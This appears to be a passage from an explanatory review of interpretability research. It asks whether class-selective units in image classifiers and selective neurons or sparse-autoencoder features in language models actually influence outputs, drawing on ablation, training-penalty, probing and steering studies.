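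Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activations to a standard average and spread, also made networks more tolerant of ablation. It made their feature maps less selective but increased the maps' mutual information with the class. Morcos and colleagues took these results as a sign that highly selective units may even be harmful, and warned that studying such units could be misleading. The evidence on batch normalisation is only suggestive, because the technique also changes many other things about a network.

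### What an average over classes hides

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, accepted these results but objected to judging units by overall accuracy. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on either ImageNet or Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One feature map in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

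Both results are possible because every class has the same number of test images, so the overall drop in accuracy is the average of the 365 class drops. The 23-point drop for youth hostels adds 23/365 = 0.06 points to that average, and the 15-point drop for bedrooms adds 15/365 = 0.04. With 200 test images per class, the network classified about 46 fewer youth hostels and 30 fewer bedrooms correctly, out of 73,000 images in total.

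Averaging over classes limits how much removing a specialised unit can lower overall accuracy. With 365 classes, if only one depends on the unit, losing that class completely lowers overall accuracy by at most 100/365 = 0.27 points. If removing a unit instead lowers accuracy on 100 classes by 2 points each, the average falls by 0.55 points. We should therefore expect selective units to look unimportant when judged by overall accuracy, even when their own classes depend on them heavily. This explains less on CIFAR-10, where losing one of the ten classes completely could lower accuracy by up to 10 points, and where Morcos and colleagues found the clearest negative correlation.

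Removing other units had effects similar to removing the bed unit. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. However, removing any single unit in the three layers shown lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point, if at all.

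When a unit is removed, accuracy will usually fall on at least one of the 365 classes by chance, even if the unit has no special role. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they randomly rotated the layer's activations to turn each unit into a mixture of units, set one mixture to zero, and rotated back. Removing single units reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing these random mixtures did. However, random mixtures are a weak comparison because nothing suggests that the network uses them. In their position paper on falsifiable research, Leavitt and Morcos propose a harder comparison, between units that are selective for a feature and mixtures that are selective for the same feature.

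### Reading the correlations

Zhou and colleagues also calculated correlations between selectivity and damage, recording a drop in accuracy as a negative number, so a loss of 23 points is −23. This makes the signs of the correlations easy to misread. Selectivity correlated positively with the change in overall accuracy, so removing more selective units did less damage. This agrees with the negative correlation that Morcos and colleagues found, because they record damage as a positive number. For the worst-affected class, the correlation was clearly negative, so removing more selective units did more damage to that class. For example, the correlation is negative if removing a unit with a selectivity of 0.9 changes accuracy on that class by −30 points and removing one with a selectivity of 0.3 changes it by −5.

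The L1 norm of the weights predicted both kinds of damage. Selectivity predicted damage to the worst-affected class but was less useful for predicting which class that would be. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the units of three networks and tested it on two others. It used a unit's selectivity for every class to predict the worst-affected class, and was correct for only 38% of units. Random guessing among 365 classes would be correct about 0.3% of the time, so selectivity is still informative.

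Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet reduced the damage that ablating a single unit did to the worst-affected class, and adding dropout in the last convolutional layer reduced it much more. The convolutional networks of Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation, while Zhou and colleagues' main AlexNet did not, so some of the difference in emphasis between the two papers may come from differences between the networks.

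### Groups of units that one class needs

Zhou and colleagues then removed units greedily, at each step choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class, given the units already gone. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points, averaged over all the scene classes, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect.

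Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ran a similar experiment on VGG-16, also trained on Places. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on a class in the training images, then measured the effect of removing groups of units on separate images. Measuring it on the images used to choose the units would overstate the damage. The task was to distinguish ski resorts from all other scenes, with the two categories weighted equally so that guessing gives 50% accuracy.

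| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort or not" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty units were therefore nearly sufficient for recognising ski resorts, and the network could hardly do it without them. The pattern was similar in the other classes. Removing the top 20 units for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

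The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, and detectors for these can be useful in many kinds of scene. Across the layer, the units that mattered to many classes best matched a recognisable object or material, while units that mattered to one class or none were harder to interpret. Bau and colleagues chose units by how much removing them harmed classification, so the experiment shows that each class depends on a few units, but not that a high class selectivity index would have identified them.

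### An independent replication

In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) repeated the test of Morcos and colleagues on AlexNet and VGG-19, both trained on ImageNet. They deleted each of the 4,096 units in two fully connected layers. In the first layer, the correlation between selectivity and the rise in error was −0.43 for AlexNet and −0.32 for VGG-19. In the second, it was only −0.09 and −0.10. Most of the convolutional layers also showed a negative correlation. The negative correlation thus extends to later layers than Morcos and colleagues found, and Kanda and colleagues suggest that differences in network design or training may explain this.

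They also looked at selective units whose removal *lowered* the total error. Deleting one of these units usually raised the error on its preferred category and lowered it on the others. When the preferred category got worse, the others had to improve for the total error to fall. But the preferred category did not have to get worse, so the fact that it usually did supports Zhou and colleagues.

Finally, they kept 1,000 units in the layer and varied how many of them were selective. Mixed groups performed better than groups of only selective or only unselective units. So a negative correlation in single ablations doesn't mean that a network would perform better without its selective units.

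"Unselective" is a relative term in this study. A unit that is equally active for 100 of the 1,000 categories and silent for the rest still has an index of 0.82. The median in AlexNet's first fully connected layer was 0.90, and Kanda and colleagues' example of an unselective unit scored 0.71.

### Removing many units, one layer at a time

Ablating one unit at a time can miss the importance of units that have duplicates. Amjad and colleagues therefore ranked neurons by several measures and removed increasing numbers of them, starting from the top or bottom of each ranking. They used fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the clothing pictures of Fashion MNIST, and CIFAR-10, and averaged results over 35 to 50 training runs. The measures included mutual information with the class and their own measure of selectivity, which is the largest difference, across classes, between the distribution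 of a neuron's activation on one class and its distribution over all classes.

When they ranked all the neurons of the MNIST network together, removing those with the *least* mutual information did more damage than removing neurons at random. The effect was mild in one version of the network and severe in networks trained with dropout. When they ranked each layer separately, removing the most informative neurons generally did the most damage, so only the whole-network ranking seems to confirm that informative neurons are unimportant.

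This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Four invented neurons show how it works:

| Neuron | Layer | Selectivity | Damage when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0.1 | 5 |
| 2 | First | 0.2 | 6 |
| 3 | Second | 0.7 | 1 |
| 4 | Second | 0.8 | 2 |

Within each layer, ablating the more selective neuron does more damage. Across all four neurons, however, the Spearman correlation between selectivity and damage is −0.6. In the real networks, first-layer neurons detect general patterns that provide little information about the class on their own, but the second layer cannot compute anything without them. Second-layer neurons carry more information about the class, and many are redundant.

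Amjad and colleagues conclude that one should never compare these measures between layers. They also attribute the results of Morcos and colleagues to Simpson's paradox, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues still found a negative correlation in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network when they analysed each layer separately. The two studies differ in other ways that could matter. Amjad and colleagues used no convolutional networks, and the positive relationship they found was weak in networks with batch normalisation.

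Inactive, or "dead", neurons also account for some of the positive relationship. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, only about 70 of 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, while removing all the others had a negligible effect. A dead neuron has no mutual information with the class and no effect on the output, so a layer with many dead neurons will show a good correlation between the two whatever the active neurons do.

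Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons in the fourth hidden layer before the network stopped working, yet 100 of those neurons were enough for full performance. Because of this redundancy, no single ablation could reveal the group's importance. Rankings by selectivity can also fail when one class is very easy to recognise. Every neuron in a layer may then be most selective for that class, and the ranking does not reflect whether a neuron helps to separate the other classes.

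Chen, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, also suspected that selective feature maps are redundant. For each map, they generated an image that activated it much more strongly than the average map in its layer, then counted how many other maps were even more active on that image. In the early layers of a small CIFAR-10 classifier, this number was high for selective maps and low for unselective ones. They infer that removing a selective map does little damage because other maps can take over. The relationship weakened in deeper layers and disappeared in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. The inference is also uncertain, because a map that is more active on an image need not carry the same information about it.

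### Why ablation can't settle what a network needs to learn

All these experiments remove units from a network that has finished training, so they can't show whether it needed such units to learn. A unit whose removal does little damage may still have been essential earlier in training. Ablation also can't show whether a network would do better with more or less selectivity.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore controlled selectivity during training. The class selectivity index is differentiable, so they could add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

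$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c} y_c \log \hat y_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}, \qquad \mu_{SI} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{U_l}\sum_{u=1}^{U_l} SI_u$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat y_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. The second term contains $\mu_{SI}$, which is the selectivity index $SI_u$ averaged over the $U_l$ units in each layer and then over the $L$ layers. Averaging within each layer first keeps the deeper layers, which have more units, from dominating the average. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. The output layer is exempt because its units have to be selective for classes.

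Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 and has an average selectivity of 0.35. With $\alpha = -1$, the loss is 0.69 + 0.35 = 1.04. Lowering selectivity to 0.22 would reduce the loss by 0.13, as much as raising the probability of the correct class from 0.5 to 0.57. Training therefore tends to lower selectivity, but not when doing so would reduce the probability of the correct class enough to raise the total loss.

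Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks for each setting. They used ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The results with a penalty were:

| Network | Average selectivity without penalty | Average selectivity with penalty | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | none |
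| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about −2 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about −1 point |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the lowest strength tested. ResNet18's accuracy, normally 51.6%, fell to about 25% with a strong reward. Leavitt and Morcos ruled out the possibility that accuracy fell because units were scoring highly by dying or by staying silent on nearly every image. An activation function that keeps units from dying hardly helped, and accuracy had already fallen noticeably while most units were still active on at least 80% of images.

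They conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for good performance. Their training experiments are stronger evidence for this than any ablation, because the networks could learn another solution and did. The word "harmful" in the title is well supported for selectivity above the natural level, but for the natural level itself the evidence comes from only one network out of three. Even in that network, the gain from reducing selectivity doesn't prove that selectivity was the problem, since many kinds of restriction during training help a network do better on new images.

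### Selectivity across combinations of units

A network could satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from single units into combinations of units. Suppose unit P's activation is 1.1 on every cat and 1.0 on every dog, and unit Q's is 1.0 on every cat and 1.1 on every dog. Each unit has a selectivity index of only 0.1/2.1 ≈ 0.05. But the next layer can separate cats from dogs perfectly by subtracting Q from P, which gives 0.1 for every cat and −0.1 for every dog.

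Leavitt and Morcos checked in two ways whether the penalty only mixed the units linearly. First, they compared layers of different networks using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores rotation and any other reversible linear mixing of the units. If the penalty only caused such mixing, a penalised network should be about as similar to an unpenalised one as to another penalised one. It was less similar to the unpenalised one at all but the weakest penalty in ResNet18 and at every penalty in ResNet20.

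Second, they searched each layer for the combinations of units with the highest selectivity, after shifting each combination so that its lowest value was 0. In the example, the shift turns 0.1 and −0.1 into 0.2 and 0, which gives P minus Q a selectivity index of 1. In the real networks, the upper limit on selectivity found by this search fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty reduced selectivity in combinations of units too.

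However, the limit was always higher than the selectivity of the single units, and in the last two convolutional layers it hardly changed with the penalty. Combinations of units in those layers could therefore still be selective for classes. This is expected, because the output layer has to compute a score for each class from weighted sums of the activations before it. The experiment shows that networks can do without selective individual units, but it doesn't show that they can do without selectivity altogether.

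The effects also varied with depth. Penalising selectivity in only the first three layers improved ResNet18 and made little or no difference to ResNet20. Penalising it in only the last three improved ResNet18 by less than half a point and made ResNet20 worse. Selective units therefore seem less necessary in early layers, where Morcos and colleagues had found the negative correlation.

### The first epoch of training

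It is odd that networks learn selective units in early layers if they can do without them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai, Morcos, Leavitt and colleagues (2023) looked for the reason by following ResNet-50 through its 90 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet.

They first repeated the ablation test on ten fully trained networks, each with four main blocks of layers. Removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing units in random order in the first three blocks, but more damage in the last block.

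Selectivity rose sharply in every block during the first epoch. It then fell within a few epochs in the first three blocks but stayed high in the last. In the first and third blocks, removing selective units did more damage early in training than later. At every stage, though, removing random units did more damage than removing selective ones, so selective units were never more important than the average unit.

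The clearest evidence comes from varying when a penalty was applied to the first three blocks. With a strong penalty ($\alpha = -20$) from the start, accuracy was significantly worse throughout training. When the same penalty began at the end of the first epoch, the network did about as well as one with no penalty. When the penalty ran only for the first few epochs, the network took more than 20 further epochs to recover. Extra selectivity in the early epochs didn't help either.

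Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective units in the early layers of a trained network are left over from a short period when the network needed them. They speculate that the network behaves almost linearly during that period, so later layers can pass on crude class signals from earlier layers. As support, they show that the activations of early and late layers are unusually similar during the first epochs. This comparison doesn't test whether the later layers use those signals.

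The penalty may have been strong enough to disrupt a newly initialised network for reasons unrelated to any use of selective units. If average selectivity is 0.3, a penalty of this strength adds 6 to the loss, nearly as much as the 6.9 that comes from guessing among 1,000 classes. An equally strong penalty was harmless when applied from the first epoch onwards, which counts against a simple version of this explanation, but a network may be more fragile at the very start. At $\alpha = -1$, the setting that had improved ResNet18 by 2 points, the penalty made little difference to ResNet-50 whenever it began.

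### Classes, features and other measures of success

Units can respond to things other than classes. Morcos and colleagues point out that they did not measure selectivity for features such as edges or textures, so their result may not apply to these features. An experiment by Jumpei Ukita, described by Leavitt and Morcos, provides some evidence that it doesn't. Removing units selective for edge orientation hurt accuracy more than removing less selective ones. The snow and tree units of Bau and colleagues also respond to features that matter for a class without being classes.

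The class selectivity index is also a doubtful measure of whether a unit detects a class. Suppose a unit is active on one cat picture in ten and never on anything else. Its index is 1, but it misses 90% of cat pictures. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compares several measures in AlexNet and finds that this index gives misleadingly high values. Even the most selective units missed many images of their class, responded to many images of other classes, or both. A network could hardly rely on such a unit alone, which makes it less surprising that removing one does little harm.

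Selectivity can also help or harm a network's performance on altered images, depending on the alteration. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, trained networks with different levels of selectivity and tested them on such images. Less selective networks were more robust to natural corruptions, while more selective networks were more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause a mistake.

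Recent studies mostly follow Zhou and colleagues in testing each group of units on its own class. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that zeroing class-specific neurons in an audio model hurt recognition of their classes more than zeroing random neurons did. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) covers 25 cultural groups and three models that answer questions about images. Removing the neurons most sensitive to one culture lowered performance on questions about that culture but had little effect on the rest. Random neurons are a weak baseline, though, because many of them may be barely active on the inputs tested.

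Selectivity can be a misleading guide to repairing a network. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) examines a vision model that reconstructs images, and identifies 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy noise. Restoring these neurons' activations did not improve the reconstruction, which suggests that they were not how speckle spoiled it.

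## Selective units and influential units in language models

The best-known selective unit in a language model is the sentiment neuron. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, and found that a single unit tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Researchers have since found units for grammar, language in general and many narrower concepts, and have tested how much the output depends on them. The results conflict, as they do for image classifiers. Units that respond more to sentences than to gibberish are vital to the output, while units that respond more to hard sums than to easy ones often matter no more than random units.

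In OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, researchers found the neuron by training a linear classifier to predict sentiment from the network's 4,096 units, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The classifier relied mostly on one unit. The researchers could control the sentiment of the network's text by overwriting this neuron's activation during generation, so the neuron is influential as well as selective. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) later removed it from the classifier's inputs and found that the classifier lost little accuracy, which shows that other units also carry information about sentiment. This is compatible with the neuron's influence on the text, but neither experiment shows whether the neuron is necessary when the network generates text normally.

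### Neurons for grammar in translation networks

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues compared two ways of ranking the roughly 2,000 neurons of a translation network. For the first, they trained a linear probe to predict a linguistic property, such as part of speech, and ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in the probe. The neurons they examined included one that was most active on names of months, one for negation and one for numbers. For the second, which ignores linguistic properties, they trained three networks on different data and ranked each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another network, reasoning that separately trained networks will all learn what translation requires.

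Setting the top 50 neurons in the second ranking to zero lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a standard score for similarity to human translations. Zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only half a point. The effect of zeroing neurons chosen for part of speech or word meaning fell in between. Dalvi and colleagues did not include random neurons in this comparison, so it doesn't show that linguistic neurons matter more than average ones.

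The linguistic information was also spread across many neurons. A probe for English parts of speech was 93.5% accurate when trained on all the neurons, 89.1% when retrained on the top-ranked 10%, and 80.6% when retrained on the bottom 10%. Zeroing a few highly ranked neurons therefore leaves plenty of this information for the rest of the network.

### Neurons that a probe picks and neurons that change the output

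Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested directly whether the neurons that are best for a probe are also the ones a model uses. They studied a multilingual version of BERT, with 768 neurons in each of three layers, and grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender. They compared three rankings:

- *Linear* orders neurons by their weights in a linear probe.
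- *Gaussian* repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves a probe which assumes that activations follow a bell curve.
- *Probeless* uses no probe. It averages each neuron's activation for each label, such as past and present, and puts the neurons with the largest differences first.

Probeless is thus a simple measure of response selectivity.

Earlier studies had judged a ranking by how well the probe that produced it did with only the top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov tested both probes with every ranking, including random and reversed ones. In about half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. A strong probe can therefore be accurate even with badly chosen neurons. The Gaussian probe was usually more accurate but had lower probe selectivity, which suggests that it relied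 more on memorising words.

They then changed the neurons and looked at the word BERT predicted. (BERT could see the original word, as in the main test of amnesic probing.) Zeroing was surprisingly harmless. In most cases, about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, could be set to zero without affecting the output. So they shifted the neurons towards another label instead:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha_i\,\big(q_i(z') - q_i(z)\big)$$

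Here $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $q_i(z)$ is its average for the current label, and $q_i(z')$ is its average for the other label. The factor $\alpha_i$ falls from 8 for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the last. A shift succeeds if BERT predicts the same word in a different form, such as "slept" for "sleeps". If it predicts "prepared" for "makes", the shift has damaged information other than the label.

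Shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 changed 49% of predictions, and 37% of all predictions were the right word with the wrong gender. Zeroing the same 50 neurons changed 1% of predictions and produced none of the intended kind. The table gives the share of successful shifts in layer 12 at the point where adding more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons shifted in brackets:

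| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking was the best at picking small sets of neurons for a probe but the worst at finding influential neurons. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same. However, the simplest measure of selectivity, a difference between averages, usually found the most influential neurons, which gives some support to the other side of the argument.

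However, the test favours Probeless. It shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between its averages, and Probeless ranks neurons by that same difference, so the neurons Probeless selects get the largest shifts. The shifts are also far larger than normal variation. If the top neuron averages 0.2 on present-tense verbs and 0.6 on past-tense verbs, the shift adds 8 × 0.4 = 3.2. If a shift this large changes BERT's output, it shows that BERT can respond to the neuron, but not that BERT relies on it in ordinary text.

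### Language units

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing brain activity while people read sentences with activity while they read strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same test to 18 language models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words from the brain studies. Their units were the individual numbers that each transformer block passes on to the next, which come to 131,072 in a model with 32 blocks and 4,096 numbers per block. They ranked the units by Welch's $t$, which divides the difference between two averages by its uncertainty:

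$$t = \frac{\bar a_{\text{sentences}} - \bar a_{\text{non-words}}}{\sqrt{s_1^2/240 + s_2^2/240}}$$

The $s$ terms are the standard deviations of the unit's activation in the two conditions. A small but consistent difference between conditions can get a higher $t$ than a large but variable one. For example, a unit with averages of 0.5 and 0.3 and standard deviations of 0.4 gets a $t$ of 5.5, while a unit with averages of 5 and 4 and standard deviations of 6 gets only 1.8.

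They ablated the top units in ten of the models and, for comparison, equal numbers of random units from the rest of each model. The scores below are averages over three benchmarks of grammar and language understanding:

| Model | Intact | Top 0.125% ablated | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 77.7 | 54.9 | 41.0 | 76.0 |
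| Llama 2 13B | 75.8 | 69.3 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 68.8 |

In Gemma 2B, 0.125% of the units is 46. Across the ten models, ablating the most selective 1% of units lowered benchmark scores by 13 to 39 points. Ablating random units lowered scores by less than 3 points in every model except Gemma 2B, where scores fell by 9. This is some of the clearest evidence that selectivity can predict influence, and the selective units were chosen using sentences that were not in the benchmarks.

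It is less clear that the units are specific to language. After the ablation, most of the models could not even continue "The quick brown fox" sensibly. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that such a model fails at any task given in words, whereas people with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic. Ablating units needed for every kind of processing would have much the same effect. However, the units responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences, which supports a more specific role.

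The random units are also an imperfect comparison, because the language units were clustered in certain layers and the random ones came from the whole model. Removing many units from one layer may do more harm than removing the same number across the whole model. A fairer control would draw random units from the same layers.

### Units for reasoning and beliefs

The same method worked much less well for other abilities. To find units for demanding reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard sums with easy ones. To find units for *theory of mind*, which is reasoning about what others think, they compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or other records. They then ablated the top 1% of units and tested the models on multiple-choice questions. The results, in percent correct, differed widely between models:

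| Model and test | Intact | Selective units ablated | Random units ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini, mathematics | 40.3 | 32.1 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, mathematics | 48.8 | 39.8 | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B, theory of mind | 72.5 | 63.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, theory of mind | 70.6 | 66.8 | 53.5 |

In the last row, random units mattered far more than the selective ones.

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, larger test by an overlapping team, on 11 language models and five models that also process images, with up to 90 billion parameters. The team used three benchmarks for each ability and drew 15 random sets of units per model instead of the earlier three. Ablating the selected units did not reduce performance significantly more than ablating random units or the units with the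 lowest activations. On one set of mathematics problems, ablating the units with the lowest activations reduced performance the most. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating the units chosen with sums reduced performance more than ablating the units chosen with stories about beliefs.

Blocks can pass on negative values, so the "lowest" units may include some with large negative activations. If so, setting them to zero removes strong signals, and these units are not a neutral control. If their activations are instead close to zero, the damage from ablating them is odd, since setting them to zero would change little.

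Poorly chosen stimuli may explain part of the failure. Hard and easy sums differ in the size of their numbers as well as in difficulty, and ten stories per condition is a small sample. Jamaa and colleagues recommend using broader sets of stimuli and looking inside the blocks as well as at their outputs. Until someone does this, the negative result is stronger evidence against these particular contrasts than against the idea of specialised units.

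Contrasts for grammar have been better at finding influential units. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) located the units in seven models that respond most to each of 67 English grammatical phenomena. They report that the same units respond to different sentences containing the same phenomenon, and that the models' grammatical performance depends on these units. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result for parts of speech in Llama 3. Ablating key neurons for adjectives changed the part of speech in 59.2% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random neurons. For nouns, the figures were 22.3% and 4.9%.

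### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues scored sparse autoencoder features separately for what activates them and for how they affect the output. Both scores rely on a list of tokens for each feature. To make the list, they multiply the feature's direction by the weights that the model uses to turn its final activations into token predictions, and keep the 20 tokens with the highest results. These are the tokens the feature would promote if it acted on the output directly.

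The *input score* is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also on its list. If 82 of the top 100 tokens are on the list, the score is 0.82.

For the *output score*, one gives the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and turns the feature up strongly. One then takes the token from the list that ranks highest among the model's predictions and computes

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

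where $r$ is the token's rank, $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $p$ is the token's probability. The output score is the increase in $P$ over the normal run. With 1,000 tokens in the vocabulary, a token at rank 100 with a probability of 0.02 gives a $P$ of 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. Those in the last third mostly had high output scores and input scores near zero, and in between both scores were low. One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. Turning it up had no useful effect, and eventually the model started repeating "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it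 up made the model write fluently about hair.

A few features scored high on both, but they were awkward to use for steering the model's text towards a concept. Turning up a feature for "contact" produced "lenses", as if the model had just read "contact".

Features with a high output score may still be selective, because the input score is high only if a feature is activated by the same words that it promotes. A feature that is active only before the word "hair", for example after "her long blonde", could have an input score of 0 and a class selectivity index close to 1. The scores therefore show that features seldom promote the words they detect, but not that selective and influential features are separate groups.

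### What the output score does for steering

Choosing features by output score improved steering. Without a filter, the steered text contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. Dropping features with an output score below 0.01, about 60% of them, raised the average by around 0.4, and keeping only those above 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Dropping random features made no real difference. Part of the gain is expected because the score and the test both count the same tokens.

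AxBench, a benchmark for steering, is a more independent test because it also rates whether the text is fluent and follows instructions. Arad and colleagues' unfiltered features scored 0.293 on average in layer 20 of the larger model and 0.387 in layer 31. With a minimum output score of 0.1, the averages rose to 0.546 and 0.470, which is 1.9 and 1.2 times as high. The "2–3x" improvement in their abstract compares the filtered features with lower scores from the AxBench paper. Prompting the model to write about the concept scored about 1.07. The filtered averages leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter, so they don't show that steering works for every concept.

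An output score measures how a feature affects the model's output when its activation is artificially set high. But the feature may rarely be active in ordinary text, and it contributes nothing when inactive. Attribution patching takes the feature's actual activation into account, so it is better suited to finding which features produced a particular output.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) tests features for selectivity and then for influence. It first keeps the 300 features whose activation frequency rises most from neutral prompts to task prompts. It then sets each feature to a fixed strength and discards those that barely change the model's predictions. Even so, in a model with 9 billion parameters, 46% of the remaining features in layer 36 did not respond sufficiently at the strongest setting tested, compared with 2.7% in layer 20.

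### Two descriptions of one feature

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, scored written descriptions of features instead of the features themselves. The usual way to get a description is to show a language model the texts that most activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also made descriptions from the words a feature promotes. They tested each description in two ways:

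- *Input test*: a language model writes five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average.
- *Output test*: the researchers turn up the feature, and separately two random features, while the model writes. A judge model has to pick which of the three sets of texts fits the description, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

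Descriptions based on activating texts generally did better on the input test, and descriptions based on promoted words did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combinations of the two were usually best on both tests.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features. They were similar for 41% and had no clear connection for 13%. For 23%, the promoted words expressed a broader version of the concept in the activating texts. For the remaining 23%, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. For instance, one feature is active on sentences about business and competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". This feature is selective and influential, but no one could infer its effect from its selectivity alone. The sample contained only descriptions that had passed both tests, so the two descriptions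 probably agree less often for features in general.

What a feature appears to respond to also depends on which texts researchers test. In some of these autoencoders, up to 29% of the features had been considered dead because no text in a large collection activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the words that these features promote to find prompts that would activate them. They succeeded for 62% of the dead features they sampled from the shared stream, but only 9% of those from inside the blocks.

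### Why selective units can lack influence

One reason is that other units carry the same information. This could explain why Antverg and Belinkov could zero hundreds of BERT neurons without effect, although some of those neurons may be unused. Units that carry the same information need not be active at the same time. Suppose the cat network had a backup unit with a weight of 2 that becomes active on a cat only if B is inactive. Ablating B would then do no harm, because the backup would take over. In every normal run, the backup would be inactive, so its selectivity index would be 0.

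Another reason is that later layers may not use the information, at least not in the form the unit provides. The feature for "primary" may be an example, but a low output score is weak evidence, because a feature in an early layer can affect the output through later features without directly promoting the words on its list. To show that a feature is unused, one would have to ablate it and its possible copies on texts where it is active and find no change in any prediction.

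Some units also have an effect only in combination, like D and E in the earlier toy network. Arad and colleagues changed one feature at a time and acknowledge that combinations may behave differently. Sparse autoencoders often split a single concept among several similar features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds, across several tasks and steering methods, that picking the features most strongly associated with a behaviour is not the best way to produce it. Features whose directions are close to that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, even when their activations did not rank them highest. The paper therefore suggests adding these neighbours to the selected features.
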